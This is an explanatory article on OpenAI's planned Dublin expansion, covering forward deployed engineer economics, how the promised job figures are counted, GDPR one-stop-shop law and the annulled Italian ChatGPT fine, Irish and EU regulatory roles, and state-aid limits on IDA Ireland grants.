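Barron's found that Anthropic had not kept up with OpenAI in hiring forward deployed engineers. Yet Anthropic gets roughly 80 per cent of its revenue from businesses, and in the third quarter it had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of only $567 million. A popular product evidently can spread through companies without as many engineers to install it as OpenAI has. Anthropic still seems to think it needs them, though. Its own openings for the job also reached a record in November, and it has committed $100 million to training 10,000 forward deployed engineers by the end of 2027, starting with people from consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte.

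Critics of the model point out that it grows only with headcount. Software companies became very profitable by selling the same program many times, but an engineer can work in only one customer's office at a time. OpenAI's response is to reuse work across projects. The Dublin deployment lead's success depends partly on how often other projects adopt the same patterns, and OpenAI has a separate platform team for this in San Francisco. OpenAI is also handing some of the labour to other firms through a partner network, to which it committed $150 million in June, and aims to train 300,000 certified consultants by the end of 2026.

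So far, OpenAI's hiring supports the critics' view. It bought two firms for their engineers within about two months and kept advertising for more. If reuse were already saving a lot of labour, one might expect hiring to slow, although demand could be growing faster than the savings. The partner consultancies are a better answer to the critics, since their staff are not on OpenAI's payroll. But they may keep the fees and the close relationship with the customer, which are much of what OpenAI wanted from doing the work itself.

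The resemblance to consultancy is also a financial worry. Barron's mentions critics who fear that expensive, labour-intensive work will spoil the economics of a software business. Luke Morison, an analyst at Canaccord Genuity, replied that deployment is a main bottleneck for AI, and that ventures like the Deployment Company let AI companies expand with money from outside backers who are also customers. This is a good defence of the Deployment Company, but it is less useful for the Dublin lab because OpenAI has announced no outside investors there. The lab has to rely on continuing usage revenue, as in the worked example.

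The most serious doubt about these jobs is whether AI will reduce the need for them. Much of the engineer's work is writing code that connects systems, and AI agents are already good at that. At BBVA, agents also did some of the checking. If agents take over most of the integration, a customer might need an engineer for a week instead of six months, or might manage with its own staff.

The November openings are the best evidence against this for now, because OpenAI and Anthropic have the most capable agents and are still hiring people for the job. Some of the work also has little to do with code. An agent can find three versions of the same customer in a database, but somebody at the insurer has to decide which one is right, which claims need a person's approval, and who is to blame if a valid claim goes unpaid. Engineers can help people settle these questions, though it isn't obvious that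 this takes an engineer.

Cheaper integration could even increase demand for these engineers. If agents allowed the engineer in the example to serve four customers a year instead of two, each customer would need to bring in only €175,000, and many more companies would be worth serving. The number of such companies would determine whether more or fewer engineers were needed. The job will probably survive for some years but involve less programming, making it more like the consultancy its critics already consider it to be.

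## What the figure of 200 jobs counts

The 200 jobs that OpenAI announced in October 2026 are posts it plans to create. News reports have mixed this number with three others: the posts OpenAI is advertising, the posts it has filled, and the total number of people it employs in Ireland. The four are far apart:

| Quantity | Figure for Dublin | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts promised | 250, then 200 more | July and October 2026 |
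| Posts advertised | At least 14 | Shortly before the October announcement |
| Posts filled since the July promise | About 20 | July to October 2026 |
| Total staff | More than 120 | October 2026 |

The number of posts filled is an estimate. OpenAI had over 100 employees in Ireland in July and over 120 in October, so its staff grew by about 20 in eleven weeks. Both figures are rounded, so the real increase could easily have been 10 or 30. It is also a net increase, so it doesn't count people hired to replace those who left.

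OpenAI's careers page listed 781 jobs worldwide, at least 14 of them only in Dublin. Four were in customer support, four in sales and advertising, three in technical advice to customers, two in privacy engineering and one in IT support. Dublin may also have been an option for some of the jobs listed with several possible locations.

OpenAI had probably not yet started recruiting for most of the 250 jobs promised in July. It had only 14 advertisements, and the July announcement, as published by IPUT, said the new roles would be available on the careers page. However, the number of advertisements is a poor guide to the size of a hiring plan, since a company can hire several people through one advertisement or recruit without any.

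Only some of the 200 jobs belong to the applied AI lab, and the lab's share is probably well below 200.

### 450, 550 or 570

In October, OpenAI described its total commitment as "at least 450 new roles". That figure excludes existing staff. In July, Reuters added the 250 promised jobs to the 100 people already there and reported a future total of 350. Adding 450 to the same 100 gives 550. If OpenAI still had all 450 posts to fill in October, the total would be 570.

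| Reading | Calculation | Total staff | Square feet each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July promise only | 100 + 250 | 350 | 251 |
| Both promises, counted from July's staff | 100 + 250 + 200 | 550 | 160 |
| All 450 posts still to fill in October | 120 + 450 | 570 | 154 |
| 450 as the total | 120 + 330 | 450 | 196 |

The total of 550 is the more natural reading. OpenAI promised in July to add 250 roles over the following two years, so new posts filled in August or September should count towards the 250. The difference of 20 is small anyway, and "at least" allows for more.

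The last row comes from The Irish Times, which wrote beneath its October headline that the move would bring the number of roles OpenAI "will have" in Ireland to 450. This fits neither calculation. If 450 included the 120 people already employed, OpenAI would have only 330 posts left to create. The article itself described the 450 as jobs OpenAI had committed to create, and mentioned the existing 120 separately.

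The Irish Times was still repeating the mistake on 4 December, when it wrote that OpenAI would expand its headcount "up to 450 staff". The words "up to" also turn the company's minimum into a maximum. Anyone who checks the promise against that figure would conclude that OpenAI had kept it even if the office were about 100 people smaller than the one the company described.

### What the size of the building suggests

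OpenAI leased 88,000 square feet in July, when its stated plans implied a staff of about 350, or about 250 square feet per person. If the staff reaches 550 to 570, that falls to about 155 to 160 square feet per person.

OpenAI's London office is almost the same size as the Dublin building. According to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to move to first permanent London office* (2026), it has 88,500 square feet and room for up to 544 people, or about 163 square feet each. At that density, the Dublin building would hold about 540. When it signed the lease, OpenAI may therefore have expected to grow beyond 350 people, in which case it had already planned some of October's 200 jobs in July.

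Alternatively, OpenAI may have taken the whole building simply because it was suitable and available. It took over the lease from TikTok, according to figures from the property firm Colliers in Fakti's *AI sector boosts vacancy rate* (2026). The density is also uncertain, because OpenAI's search for space in February implied a tighter layout that would fit nearly 800 people into the warehouse.

A lease also does not show that a company will hire anyone, as TikTok's abandoned expansion in the same building illustrates. OpenAI had about 200 staff in London when it announced an office there for 544 people.

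### When the jobs are due

In July, OpenAI said it would create 250 jobs over two years, which gives it until July 2028. The October announcement, as TechCentral.ie printed it, gives no deadline for the other 200, so OpenAI could fill them very slowly without breaking its word. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI had committed to create all 450 "in the coming months", but in the next sentence it gave the timescale for the 250 July jobs as "the next couple of years", which matches what OpenAI said in July.

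Anthropic was more specific. *AI company Anthropic announces 200 jobs in Ireland*, from the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, reported that Anthropic would create its 200 jobs between the announcement and 2027. They would bring its Irish staff close to 300, according to the report, which separates the new jobs from the total.

OpenAI would have to hire much faster to create all 450 jobs by July 2028. About 20 people joined between July and October, or fewer than two a week. To fill the remaining posts, about 430, it would have to hire between four and five people a week.

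How long the jobs will take to fill depends on whether hiring speeds up. OpenAI's Irish staff grew from 60 in February to about 120 in October. If the company keeps adding 60 people every eight months, it will have 550 in the middle of 2031. If its staff instead keep doubling every eight months, it will reach that number in spring 2028. Doubling is easier for an office of 60 than for one of 300, so a date between the two seems most likely.

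### How often announced jobs appear

Nobody seems to have published an official audit of how many jobs announced with IDA Ireland's support were later created. In 2012 Peadar Tóibín, a member of the Irish parliament, asked the government for the information such an audit would need. For each announcement, he wanted the number of jobs expected, the timetable, and the company's staff numbers at the time and since.

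In a reply recorded in the Irish parliament's *Job Creation Issues* (2012), the minister referred the questioner to the list of announcements on IDA Ireland's website. But companies report their actual staff numbers in confidence, and the state published job gains and losses only as county totals. The minister added that companies typically create announced jobs over three to five years.

The national totals that ministers do give can make announcements look remarkably reliable. An answer published by the Oireachtas (2015) set the jobs announced by IDA Ireland's client companies beside the jobs created at those companies:

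| Year | Jobs announced | Jobs created |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 5,875 | 14,432 |
| 2012 | 8,287 | 15,215 |
| 2013 | 5,408 | 15,104 |
| 2014 | 6,508 | 15,012 |
| Total | 26,078 | 59,763 |

The second column shows 2.3 times as many jobs created as were announced, but it covers every IDA client, including companies that had announced nothing. IDA Ireland approved 653 investments in those four years and publicly announced fewer than half of them, according to another answer published by the Oireachtas (2015). Many of the jobs created in a given year also come from projects announced years before, as a minister acknowledged in the Oireachtas (2012) when giving similar totals for 2010 and 2011. The ratio could therefore stay above two even if half of all announced jobs were never created.

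The text of the 2015 answer gives a total of over 40,000 jobs announced, which seems to include those of Enterprise Ireland, the agency for Irish-owned companies. For 2013, an earlier answer in the Oireachtas (2014) gave 13,367 jobs created instead of 15,104. The 15,104 figure includes jobs that were not full-time, which probably explains most of the difference.

"Jobs created" also leaves out the jobs that companies cut. IDA clients created 16,843 jobs in 2023 but employed 300,583 people that year (Oireachtas, 2024). That was slightly fewer than the total of at least 301,000 at the end of 2022 (Oireachtas, 2023). IDA Ireland's *Annual Report 2024* recorded 234 investments and a net gain of only 601 jobs.

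The figures for 2025 show how far apart the different measures can be:

- IDA Ireland approved 323 investments that it expected to create 15,319 jobs, according to IDA Ireland's *Annual Report 2025*.
- Client companies gained 18,249 jobs, according to the Irish Examiner's *IDA client companies commit to more than 10,400 new jobs*.
- After job losses, employment at those companies rose by 4,726, as RTÉ reported.

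The 15,319 are future jobs and the 18,249 must come largely from earlier decisions, so dividing one by the other would not give a success rate.

Evidence about particular announcements is scarce and mostly old. In October 2020, IDA Ireland and Leo Varadkar, then deputy head of government, said seven companies would create 206 jobs over three years. *IDA and Varadkar promised more than 200 jobs in one announcement*, a follow-up by the Irish investigative news site The Ditch, found that less than a quarter of those jobs had appeared. Three of the companies had promised 112 jobs between them and employed at most a handful of people in Ireland. The other four had promised 94 and employed fewer than 50.

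The Ditch seems to have done its count some months before the three years were up, and one announcement is not enough to estimate a failure rate for all announcements. IDA Ireland replied that progress at such young companies is rarely steady and that many other investments exceed their announced numbers. That may be true, but the agency gave The Ditch no figures for those investments.

Jones and Wren (2004), in *Do Inward Investors Achieve their Job Targets?*, studied new foreign-owned plants in north-east England between 1985 and 1998, comparing the jobs each plant promised in its initial investment with the employment it achieved. On average the plants met their targets, but the larger ones fell somewhat short. Jones and Wren argued that larger plants may deliberately overstate their numbers, and advised scepticism about the claims of both investors and development agencies.

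This is better evidence than the Irish totals because it compares promises and results at the same plants. But it is nearly 30 years old and covers start-up plants, whereas OpenAI is expanding an existing office of engineers, sales staff and lawyers. An office can hire without waiting for a production line and shrink without abandoning expensive machinery.

OpenAI is more likely to create the jobs it has promised than the companies in The Ditch's report, since it already has more than 120 people in Dublin and has leased a large building for them. The last 200 jobs are less certain than the first 100, because OpenAI is losing a great deal of money and has set no deadline for the jobs it announced in October.

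### How to check this promise

OpenAI Ireland's annual accounts are the most reliable check because an auditor examines them. OpenAI Ireland divides its average staff numbers, which include directors, as follows:

| Year | Administration | Other staff | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 (from registration in March) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2024 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

The accounts list four directors, so the number of ordinary employees was somewhat lower. They also cover only this company, so they might leave out any engineers the OpenAI Deployment Company employed in Dublin.

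The main drawback is delay. The auditor signed the 2024 accounts on 15 July 2025, so the 2026 accounts will probably be ready around July 2027. They will also give the average number of staff for the year, which is lower than the year-end number when a company is growing. If OpenAI's Irish staff rose steadily from 50 to 130 during 2026, the accounts would show 90.

The same thing has happened in Britain. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's UK company had 110 staff on average that year, but by April 2026 OpenAI employed about 200 people in London. For Dublin, the first full calendar year after the July 2028 deadline is 2029, so a clean comparison with the promised total may not be possible until mid-2030.

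Vacancies give a quicker but rougher indication. A reader can check whether OpenAI's careers page lists many more than 14 jobs that name Dublin. Advertisements for forward deployed engineers in Dublin would be the clearest sign that OpenAI is staffing the lab. A vacancy that disappears is harder to interpret, because OpenAI may have filled or cancelled it.

IDA Ireland's annual results, such as *Overall Performance* for 2025, come out sooner than the accounts but combine all its client companies, of which there were 1,884 in 2025. In the first half of 2026, its clients committed to create 10,410 jobs, according to IDA Ireland (2026). The Department of Enterprise's *Annual Employment Survey 2025* counts filled posts, but it also combines companies, including clients of other state agencies. These totals would look much the same whether OpenAI created all 200 promised jobs or none of them.

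Subtracting one year's published total from the next can also mislead. IDA Ireland's annual reports give 302,566 employees for 2024 and 312,468 for 2025, a difference of about 9,900, but the reported net rise was 4,726. The agency seems to have revised the 2024 total upwards by about 5,000, roughly 25 times the number of jobs OpenAI has promised.

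## What an EU headquarters decides under data protection law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, a company's main regulator depends on where in the EU it is established or, if it has offices in several EU countries, on which office makes the decisions about people's data. The number of people OpenAI employs in Dublin therefore has little bearing on who regulates it. Since February 2024, OpenAI's Irish company has given it a single main regulator, Ireland's Data Protection Commission. That status led an Italian court to annul a €15 million fine against OpenAI in March 2026.

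"EU headquarters", the phrase in the October announcement, is a commercial label with no effect in data protection law. People easily confuse it with terms that do have one, or that sound as if they should:

| Term | What makes the Dublin office one | Effect on who supervises OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters | OpenAI calls it that | None by itself |
| Registered company | An entry in the Irish companies register | None by itself |
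| Single establishment | It is the only place in the EU where OpenAI has a real and stable operation | The Irish authority leads |
| Main establishment | OpenAI has several establishments in the EU, and Dublin decides why and how it uses personal data | The Irish authority leads |

The Data Protection Commission recognised the Irish company as OpenAI's establishment in the EU on 15 February 2024, nearly 11 months after OpenAI had registered it. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) mistakenly gives February 2024, the month of recognition, as the month OpenAI set up the company.

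### Main establishments and the one-stop-shop

Under Article 4(16) of the GDPR, a company's main establishment is normally its "place of central administration" in the EU, roughly the office where it takes its most important decisions. If another of its EU offices decides why and how it uses personal data, and can have those decisions carried out, that office is the main establishment instead.

American companies commonly have a European head office that carries out decisions made in California. In 2023, France's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities agree on common interpretations, whether such an office counts as a main establishment. The Board answered in *Opinion 04/2024 on the notion of main establishment of a controller* (2024) that a company that takes these decisions outside the EU has no main establishment in the EU,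 and any national authority can act against it. The Board relied partly on the history of the law. The European Commission's first draft would have allowed a main establishment even where a company took no such decisions in the EU, but legislators removed that part.

The company has to prove where it makes its decisions about data. Its privacy policy and internal records of how it uses data can help, but the authorities may look at the facts and disagree. The Board described a regional headquarters as only a starting point for that inquiry.

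The Board adopted this opinion two days before Ireland's Data Protection Commission recognised OpenAI Ireland. The opinion did not prevent that recognition, because it concerns companies with establishments in several EU countries. The Board expressly excluded companies with only one EU establishment, which is how the Data Protection Commission classified OpenAI.

A company with either kind of establishment benefits from the one-stop-shop. Under Article 56, the authority in the country of that establishment becomes the lead authority for the company's cross-border use of data. If people in Spain and Poland complained about how ChatGPT handled their data, the Data Protection Commission would investigate and send a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They could object, and if the authorities still disagreed, the Board would settle the dispute with a binding decision. In 2021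 the Board made the Irish authority significantly increase a fine on WhatsApp, to €225 million, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close*.

The other authorities can still handle a case that substantially affects people only in their own country, unless the lead authority takes it over, and they can impose temporary measures in an emergency.

### The Italian fine

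OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so every national data protection authority could act against it. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Four days later OpenAI registered its Irish company. On 30 March the Italian authority, the Garante, temporarily banned ChatGPT from using Italians' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. OpenAI restored it within weeks, after adding a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check.

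The registration cannot have been a response to the ban, which came six days later. It could have been a response to the fault, but four days is very little time to choose a country. The court that later heard the case made no finding about OpenAI's motives.

The Garante opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2024, 20 days before the Irish recognition. It carried on afterwards, held a hearing in April, and on 2 November 2024 fined OpenAI €15 million. It also ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign on Italian television and radio, in newspapers and online. The Garante's findings were that OpenAI had:

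- failed to notify it of the data breach of March 2023
- trained its models on personal data without an adequate legal basis
- explained its use of data poorly in its privacy policy
- provided no system to verify users' ages
- failed to carry out an earlier information campaign as ordered.

The Garante sent the Irish authority the part of the case it considered ongoing and kept the infringements it considered finished before 15 February 2024.

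OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision, and its full reasoning became public on 28 May. It examined only the first ground, that the Garante was no longer the competent authority, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Wilson Sonsini, the law firm that represented OpenAI, called the result a landmark victory in its announcement but did not mention why the company had won.

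The Garante's findings may well have been right. The Cross-Border Data Forum article questioned whether the fine was proportionate but considered the findings hard to contest. Canadian regulators concluded in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, PPC Land reported.

### The court's reasoning

The court's argument depends on six steps, which can be reconstructed from ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, and from PPC Land's account:

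1. ChatGPT's use of personal data crossed borders, so the one-stop-shop would apply once OpenAI had a main or single establishment in the EU.
2. OpenAI had a single establishment in Ireland from 15 February 2024.
3. If a company gains such an establishment while a case is pending, the case moves to the new lead authority. Only a final decision fixes competence for good.
4. This applies to finished infringements as well as continuing ones.
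5. None of the exceptions, such as those for local and urgent cases, applied.
6. The Garante took its final decision in November 2024, almost nine months too late.

The rule about pending cases comes from the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019). The Board wrote that "every pending proceeding" would go to the authority of the country where the company had set up its establishment, and the court read that part correctly. The opinion is guidance, not legislation, but the GDPR has no provision for an establishment set up during a case.

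The court's reasoning was weaker when it applied the rule to finished infringements. In its opinion, the Board wrote that the questions before it "mainly" concerned continuing infringements, and the court reasoned that "mainly" does not mean "only". That is true, but the Board also explained that it used the word because an infringement has to last for a while for an establishment to change in the meantime. The Board does not seem to have had in mind conduct that ended before the company had any establishment in the EU. According to Cross-Border Data Forum, the Board's ChatGPT taskforce also wrote in May 2024 that authorities should transfer pending cases about continuing infringements, which is close to the distinction the Garante made.

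A better, practical reason for the court's reading is that the Garante's approach would require an authority to establish what the infringement was and when it ended before anyone knew whether that authority was entitled to decide the case. Courts normally settle competence first. The Garante also invoked the principle that the law in force at the time of an act governs it. The court answered that OpenAI's circumstances, not the law, had changed between 2022 and 2024, and the Board's opinion dealt with that kind of change.

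The court found further support in how other countries' authorities acted. Those that had opened investigations into OpenAI sent their files to Dublin after February 2024, and only Italy's went on to a final decision. This shows that the court's reading was the usual one, though an authority might also be glad to hand over a long and difficult case.

### Whether anyone can still act on the launch period

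*Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, criticises the judgment for explaining why Italy had lost competence but not how Ireland could have gained it over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country. If OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland at the time, Ireland had no connection with the conduct, and possibly no authority in the EU can now act on what OpenAI did in 2022 and 2023.

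The article's example of the danger is DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, which has no establishment in the EU and is under separate investigation by about a dozen authorities. Suppose it opened an office in an EU country and obtained recognition a month before one of them was due to fine it. On the court's reasoning, all of them would have to stop, and the new lead authority might be unable to punish anything DeepSeek had done before it arrived.

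ADVANT Nctm takes the opposite view of the Italian case, that the file has merely changed hands and the Irish authority will presumably deal with it. The Board's 2019 opinion supports this view, since it provides for the new lead authority to continue the proceedings and use the evidence the first one gathered. But the opinion assumes that the new authority is competent for the earlier conduct, which is the point in dispute.

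The gap, if there is one, would affect some parts of the Italian decision more than others. If OpenAI still relies on the same legal basis to train its models, the Data Protection Commission can examine that as present conduct, whatever happened in 2022. But the unreported breach and the mishandled campaign took place entirely in 2023. For those, and for any penalty over the launch itself, the objection seems too strong to dismiss, and only the EU's Court of Justice could settle it for the whole bloc.

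An appeal by the Garante could have taken the question to the Court of Justice. In March the Garante said it could not yet decide whether to appeal, because it had not seen the court's reasoning. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* ends with the annulment, and no report of an appeal seems to have appeared since. The Garante may still have appealed, as a party can file an appeal without announcing it. The question could also reach the Court of Justice if the Irish authority penalised OpenAI for its conduct before 2024 and OpenAI contested the penalty.

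The result so far is the same as if the gap existed. No other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period when the Court of Rome ruled, and the Data Protection Commission does not appear to have published one since.

### What the new jobs add

OpenAI's Irish company gained the legal status that displaced the Italian regulator when its office was still tiny. The later expansion makes the company bigger, or "thickens" it, as Stan wrote in October.

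A larger office makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of "forum shopping", in which a company picks its regulator by setting up an establishment in that regulator's country only on paper. The Board warned against this in 2019 and insisted that an establishment be real and lasting. Nobody could plausibly say that an office of several hundred people in a leased warehouse exists only on paper. Beyond that, the legal value of each new employee depends on what that person does.

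Sales staff help to show that OpenAI has a real operation in Dublin, and their work can connect the office with data processing that happens elsewhere. In 2014 the Court of Justice held that Google's search engine processed data in the context of the activities of its Spanish subsidiary, which sold advertising. But salespeople do not decide how long OpenAI keeps ChatGPT conversations or whether it trains models on them, so hiring more of them would not make Dublin a main establishment.

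Forward deployed engineers work mostly with other companies' data. When they build a system for an insurer, the insurer normally decides what the data are for and OpenAI acts on its instructions. The GDPR defines main establishment separately for companies that process data on another's instructions, but that definition also starts from the place of central administration. Basing engineers in Dublin does not make it OpenAI's place of central administration, though it is consistent with Dublin being that place.

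A main establishment must take decisions about data processing and be able to have them carried out. Of the Dublin jobs, privacy engineer comes closest to those decisions. The controls the Dublin team builds help show that Dublin can have decisions carried out, but not that it takes them. If San Francisco sets the retention period and Dublin writes the code, the job adds little evidence that Dublin is the main establishment. It would be good evidence if the team could block a product's European launch until OpenAI changed the product.

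### OpenAI's other European offices

OpenAI's offices in Paris and Munich may undermine its status as a company with a single establishment. Under the GDPR, an establishment needs only real activity through stable arrangements, whether the office is a branch or a separate company. A permanent sales team in Paris would probably qualify, as one in Dublin does.

If those offices count, OpenAI needs Dublin to be its *main* establishment, and the stricter test applies. It would have to show that its Dublin office, not San Francisco, decides why and how it uses Europeans' data. If it could not, it would lose the one-stop-shop for that use of data and face the national authorities separately, as it did in 2023. The Irish recognition of February 2024 would not protect it permanently, because the Board's 2019 opinion allows competence to change whenever the facts do, until a final decision is made.

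OpenAI could reply that its Irish company is legally responsible for European users' data, and that the offices in France and Germany only sell and support its products. A privacy policy naming the Irish company as responsible would be relevant evidence, but the authorities could still ask who really makes the decisions. OpenAI does not seem to have published which decisions its Dublin staff can make without approval from California. No authority appears to have publicly challenged the Irish recognition since the other offices opened.

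The same test would apply to senior managers. Elke Karskens, the managing director responsible for Ireland, works in London, so any decision about data made there is made outside the EU. A few people in Dublin with the authority to overrule a product team would help OpenAI's legal position more than the 200 new jobs would if none of them carried that authority.

### How the Irish authority supervises AI companies

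Most of the Data Protection Commission's (DPC) work with AI companies happens before a product reaches the public, without a formal investigation. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report the DPC published in September, calls this a "quasi-regulatory sandbox". A company that wants to launch an AI product in the EU voluntarily approaches the DPC and gives it an assessment of the risks to people's data. The DPC asks questions, including some from its counterparts in other countries, and may recommend changes. It wants at least eight weeks for this and continues to monitor the product after the launch.

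The authority does not approve products, and its recommendations are not binding. But if a company leaves a serious problem unsolved, the authority can use its legal powers. In August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop the social network X from training its chatbot, Grok, on European users' public posts. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended the following month.

Between 2021 and 2025 the authority dealt with about 180 AI products and services in this way, according to *DPC AI Report Part 1* (2026), a summary of the report by the law firm William Fry. AI accounted for about one in 35 of the unit's engagements with large technology companies in 2021 and about one in four in 2025. Of the roughly 180 products and services, 143 were generative AI. The authority began counting these separately only in 2023, when there were 25. There were 82 in 2025, which leaves 36 for 2024.

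Fifty-nine per cent of the products that companies launched after this process in 2024 and 2025 had received recommendations. The median number was three, though one case produced 18. Transparency was the most frequent subject, appearing in 72 per cent of the recommendations. Companies often failed to tell people clearly that an AI system was using their data, or for what purpose.

Over the five years, 95 per cent of the products launched without the authority delaying them. Nine launches were delayed or cancelled, seven of them in 2024 and 2025. The high percentage could mean that the authority is lenient or that companies fix most problems in time. A single delay can matter a great deal. In June 2024, for example, Meta paused its plan to train language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and it resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and measures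 to remove identifying details.

The authority supervised OpenAI, along with Google, Microsoft, TikTok and other companies. It does not seem to have published how many of the 180 products were OpenAI's, or whether any of the nine delayed launches was. In 2025 it completed four large inquiries and imposed about €531 million in fines, nearly all on TikTok, according to Mondaq's *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report*. It also had an open inquiry into X's use of public posts to train Grok.

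The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has since turned to AI agents. On 4 December 2026 it announced that it had raised "critical data protection concerns" with several global technology companies for which it is the lead authority. According to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), some of them had planned to train their models on private messages that an agent could read once a user had connected it to an email or messaging account. People who wrote to that user would probably not know that an agent was reading their messages.

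Those companies have now committed not to train on private communications, a practice the authority considers a breach of the GDPR. Several have also made commitments about health data and other sensitive information, and discussions on these continue. The statement names no companies. OpenAI would fit the description, since the Irish authority is its lead supervisor and users can connect ChatGPT to their email, but so would Google, Meta and Microsoft.

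The statement shows what this kind of supervision can achieve. The authority stopped a practice within weeks, before it began, whereas the Italian case took three years and ended with no penalty. But the public cannot see which companies made which promises, so it cannot check whether they keep them.

### What Dublin does not decide

The Irish authority's lead role covers the GDPR only. On two other important EU laws, OpenAI answers mainly to the European Commission in Brussels.

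The first is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users there over the six months to the end of March, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

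According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the service's risks to children, elections and users' mental health, among other things. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of worldwide revenue. The designation is not a finding of wrongdoing. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was preparing to comply, in a report that The Irish Times carried as *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

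It is less certain how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, interprets it as covering ChatGPT's web search but not its conversational function. The two are hard to separate because ChatGPT can search in the middle of a conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many such questions to be answered only as the Commission begins supervising the service.

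Ireland has a supporting role under the DSA. The Commission will work with Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, as Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reported. The DSA defines main establishment separately, by where a company exercises its principal financial functions and operational control. Finance and operations staff in Dublin could therefore matter more under the DSA than under the GDPR. They would affect which national regulator assists the Commission, but the Commission would still lead.

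The other law, the AI Act, sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. These include providing technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and reduce them. Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office. It has been able to impose fines for breaches since 2 August 2026.

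The Data Protection Commission (DPC) has some functions of its own under the AI Act, but Ireland still has to pass legislation to give it the corresponding powers of supervision and enforcement, according to the DPC's *What is the DPC’s role to regulate Artificial Intelligence?*. Even then, an office in Brussels will enforce the duties for general-purpose models, wherever in the EU OpenAI has its headquarters.

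## What Ireland gives, and the conflict-of-interest objection

OpenAI described the expansion as "supported by IDA Ireland" in its October statement, as printed by TechCentral.ie, but did not say what the support was. It could have been a grant of several million euros or advice and a few introductions. Neither OpenAI nor IDA Ireland appears to have disclosed a grant. When IDA Ireland welcomed OpenAI's first Dublin office in 2023, it credited the strength of Ireland's technology and start-up sector and did not mention money.

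In February 2023, a minister told the Oireachtas that IDA Ireland offers grants for capital investment, employment, training and research, along with information and advice on doing business in Ireland. The agency also introduces companies to senior people in industry and government and advises them on work permits and visas. Help with permits could be useful to OpenAI, since some of the engineers it hires will presumably come from outside the EU. Grants need approval from the agency's board, which meets monthly, according to IDA Ireland.

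### What EU rules allow in Dublin

The EU limits the subsidies that governments can give companies because a subsidy in one country can draw business away from another. Its General Block Exemption Regulation lists the kinds of aid a government can give without first asking the European Commission, and sets limits on them. A government must notify the Commission of any larger award and wait for a detailed assessment, according to EU Monitor, a website that follows EU legislation.

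The rules are strictest for IDA Ireland's capital and employment grants, which most people would associate with new jobs. The minister's answer classed them as regional aid, which governments can give only in designated areas, mostly poorer ones. The Department of Enterprise's *Regional Aid Map for Ireland*, valid until the end of 2027, includes only two places in Dublin, Lambay Island and North Bull Island, so OpenAI's building in the docklands does not qualify. In Waterford city, a large company could receive up to 15 per cent of a project's eligible costs.

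| IDA Ireland grant | Budget for 2023 | Available to a large company in the docklands? | Limit without the Commission's approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research, development and innovation | €86.3 million | Yes | €25 million to €55 million per project |
| Employment | €26.2 million | No | Not applicable |
| Training | €15.6 million | Yes | €3 million per project |
| Capital | €15.4 million | No | Not applicable |

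The limits come from the regulation's text on EUR-Lex (2023), the EU's legal database. The research limit is €55 million for mainly fundamental research, €35 million for industrial research and €25 million for experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to make new or improved products. The Dublin lab's engineers will adapt existing models for customers, so their work would come closest to experimental development, if it qualified at all. IDA Ireland also offers half the cost of a feasibility study for a larger research project, up to €1 million, according to its *IDA Innovation and RD Supports Brochure*.

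A training grant is more plausible. IDA Ireland's *Training Grant Client Guide* sets the grant at up to half the cost of a programme, with the same €3 million maximum, and requires an outside assessor to review the company's plan first. The training has to be for existing employees, so OpenAI would need to hire people before it could claim for them. Even the full €3 million would come to less than €7,000 for each of the 450 jobs OpenAI has promised, compared with the €350,000 a year that one forward deployed engineer costs in the worked example.

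OpenAI counts as a large company under these rules even though it has about 120 staff in Ireland, because the EU looks at the whole group. Any company, whatever its size or location, can also receive small amounts of state aid. The department's map gives the limit as €200,000 over three years, but the EU has since raised it to €300,000.

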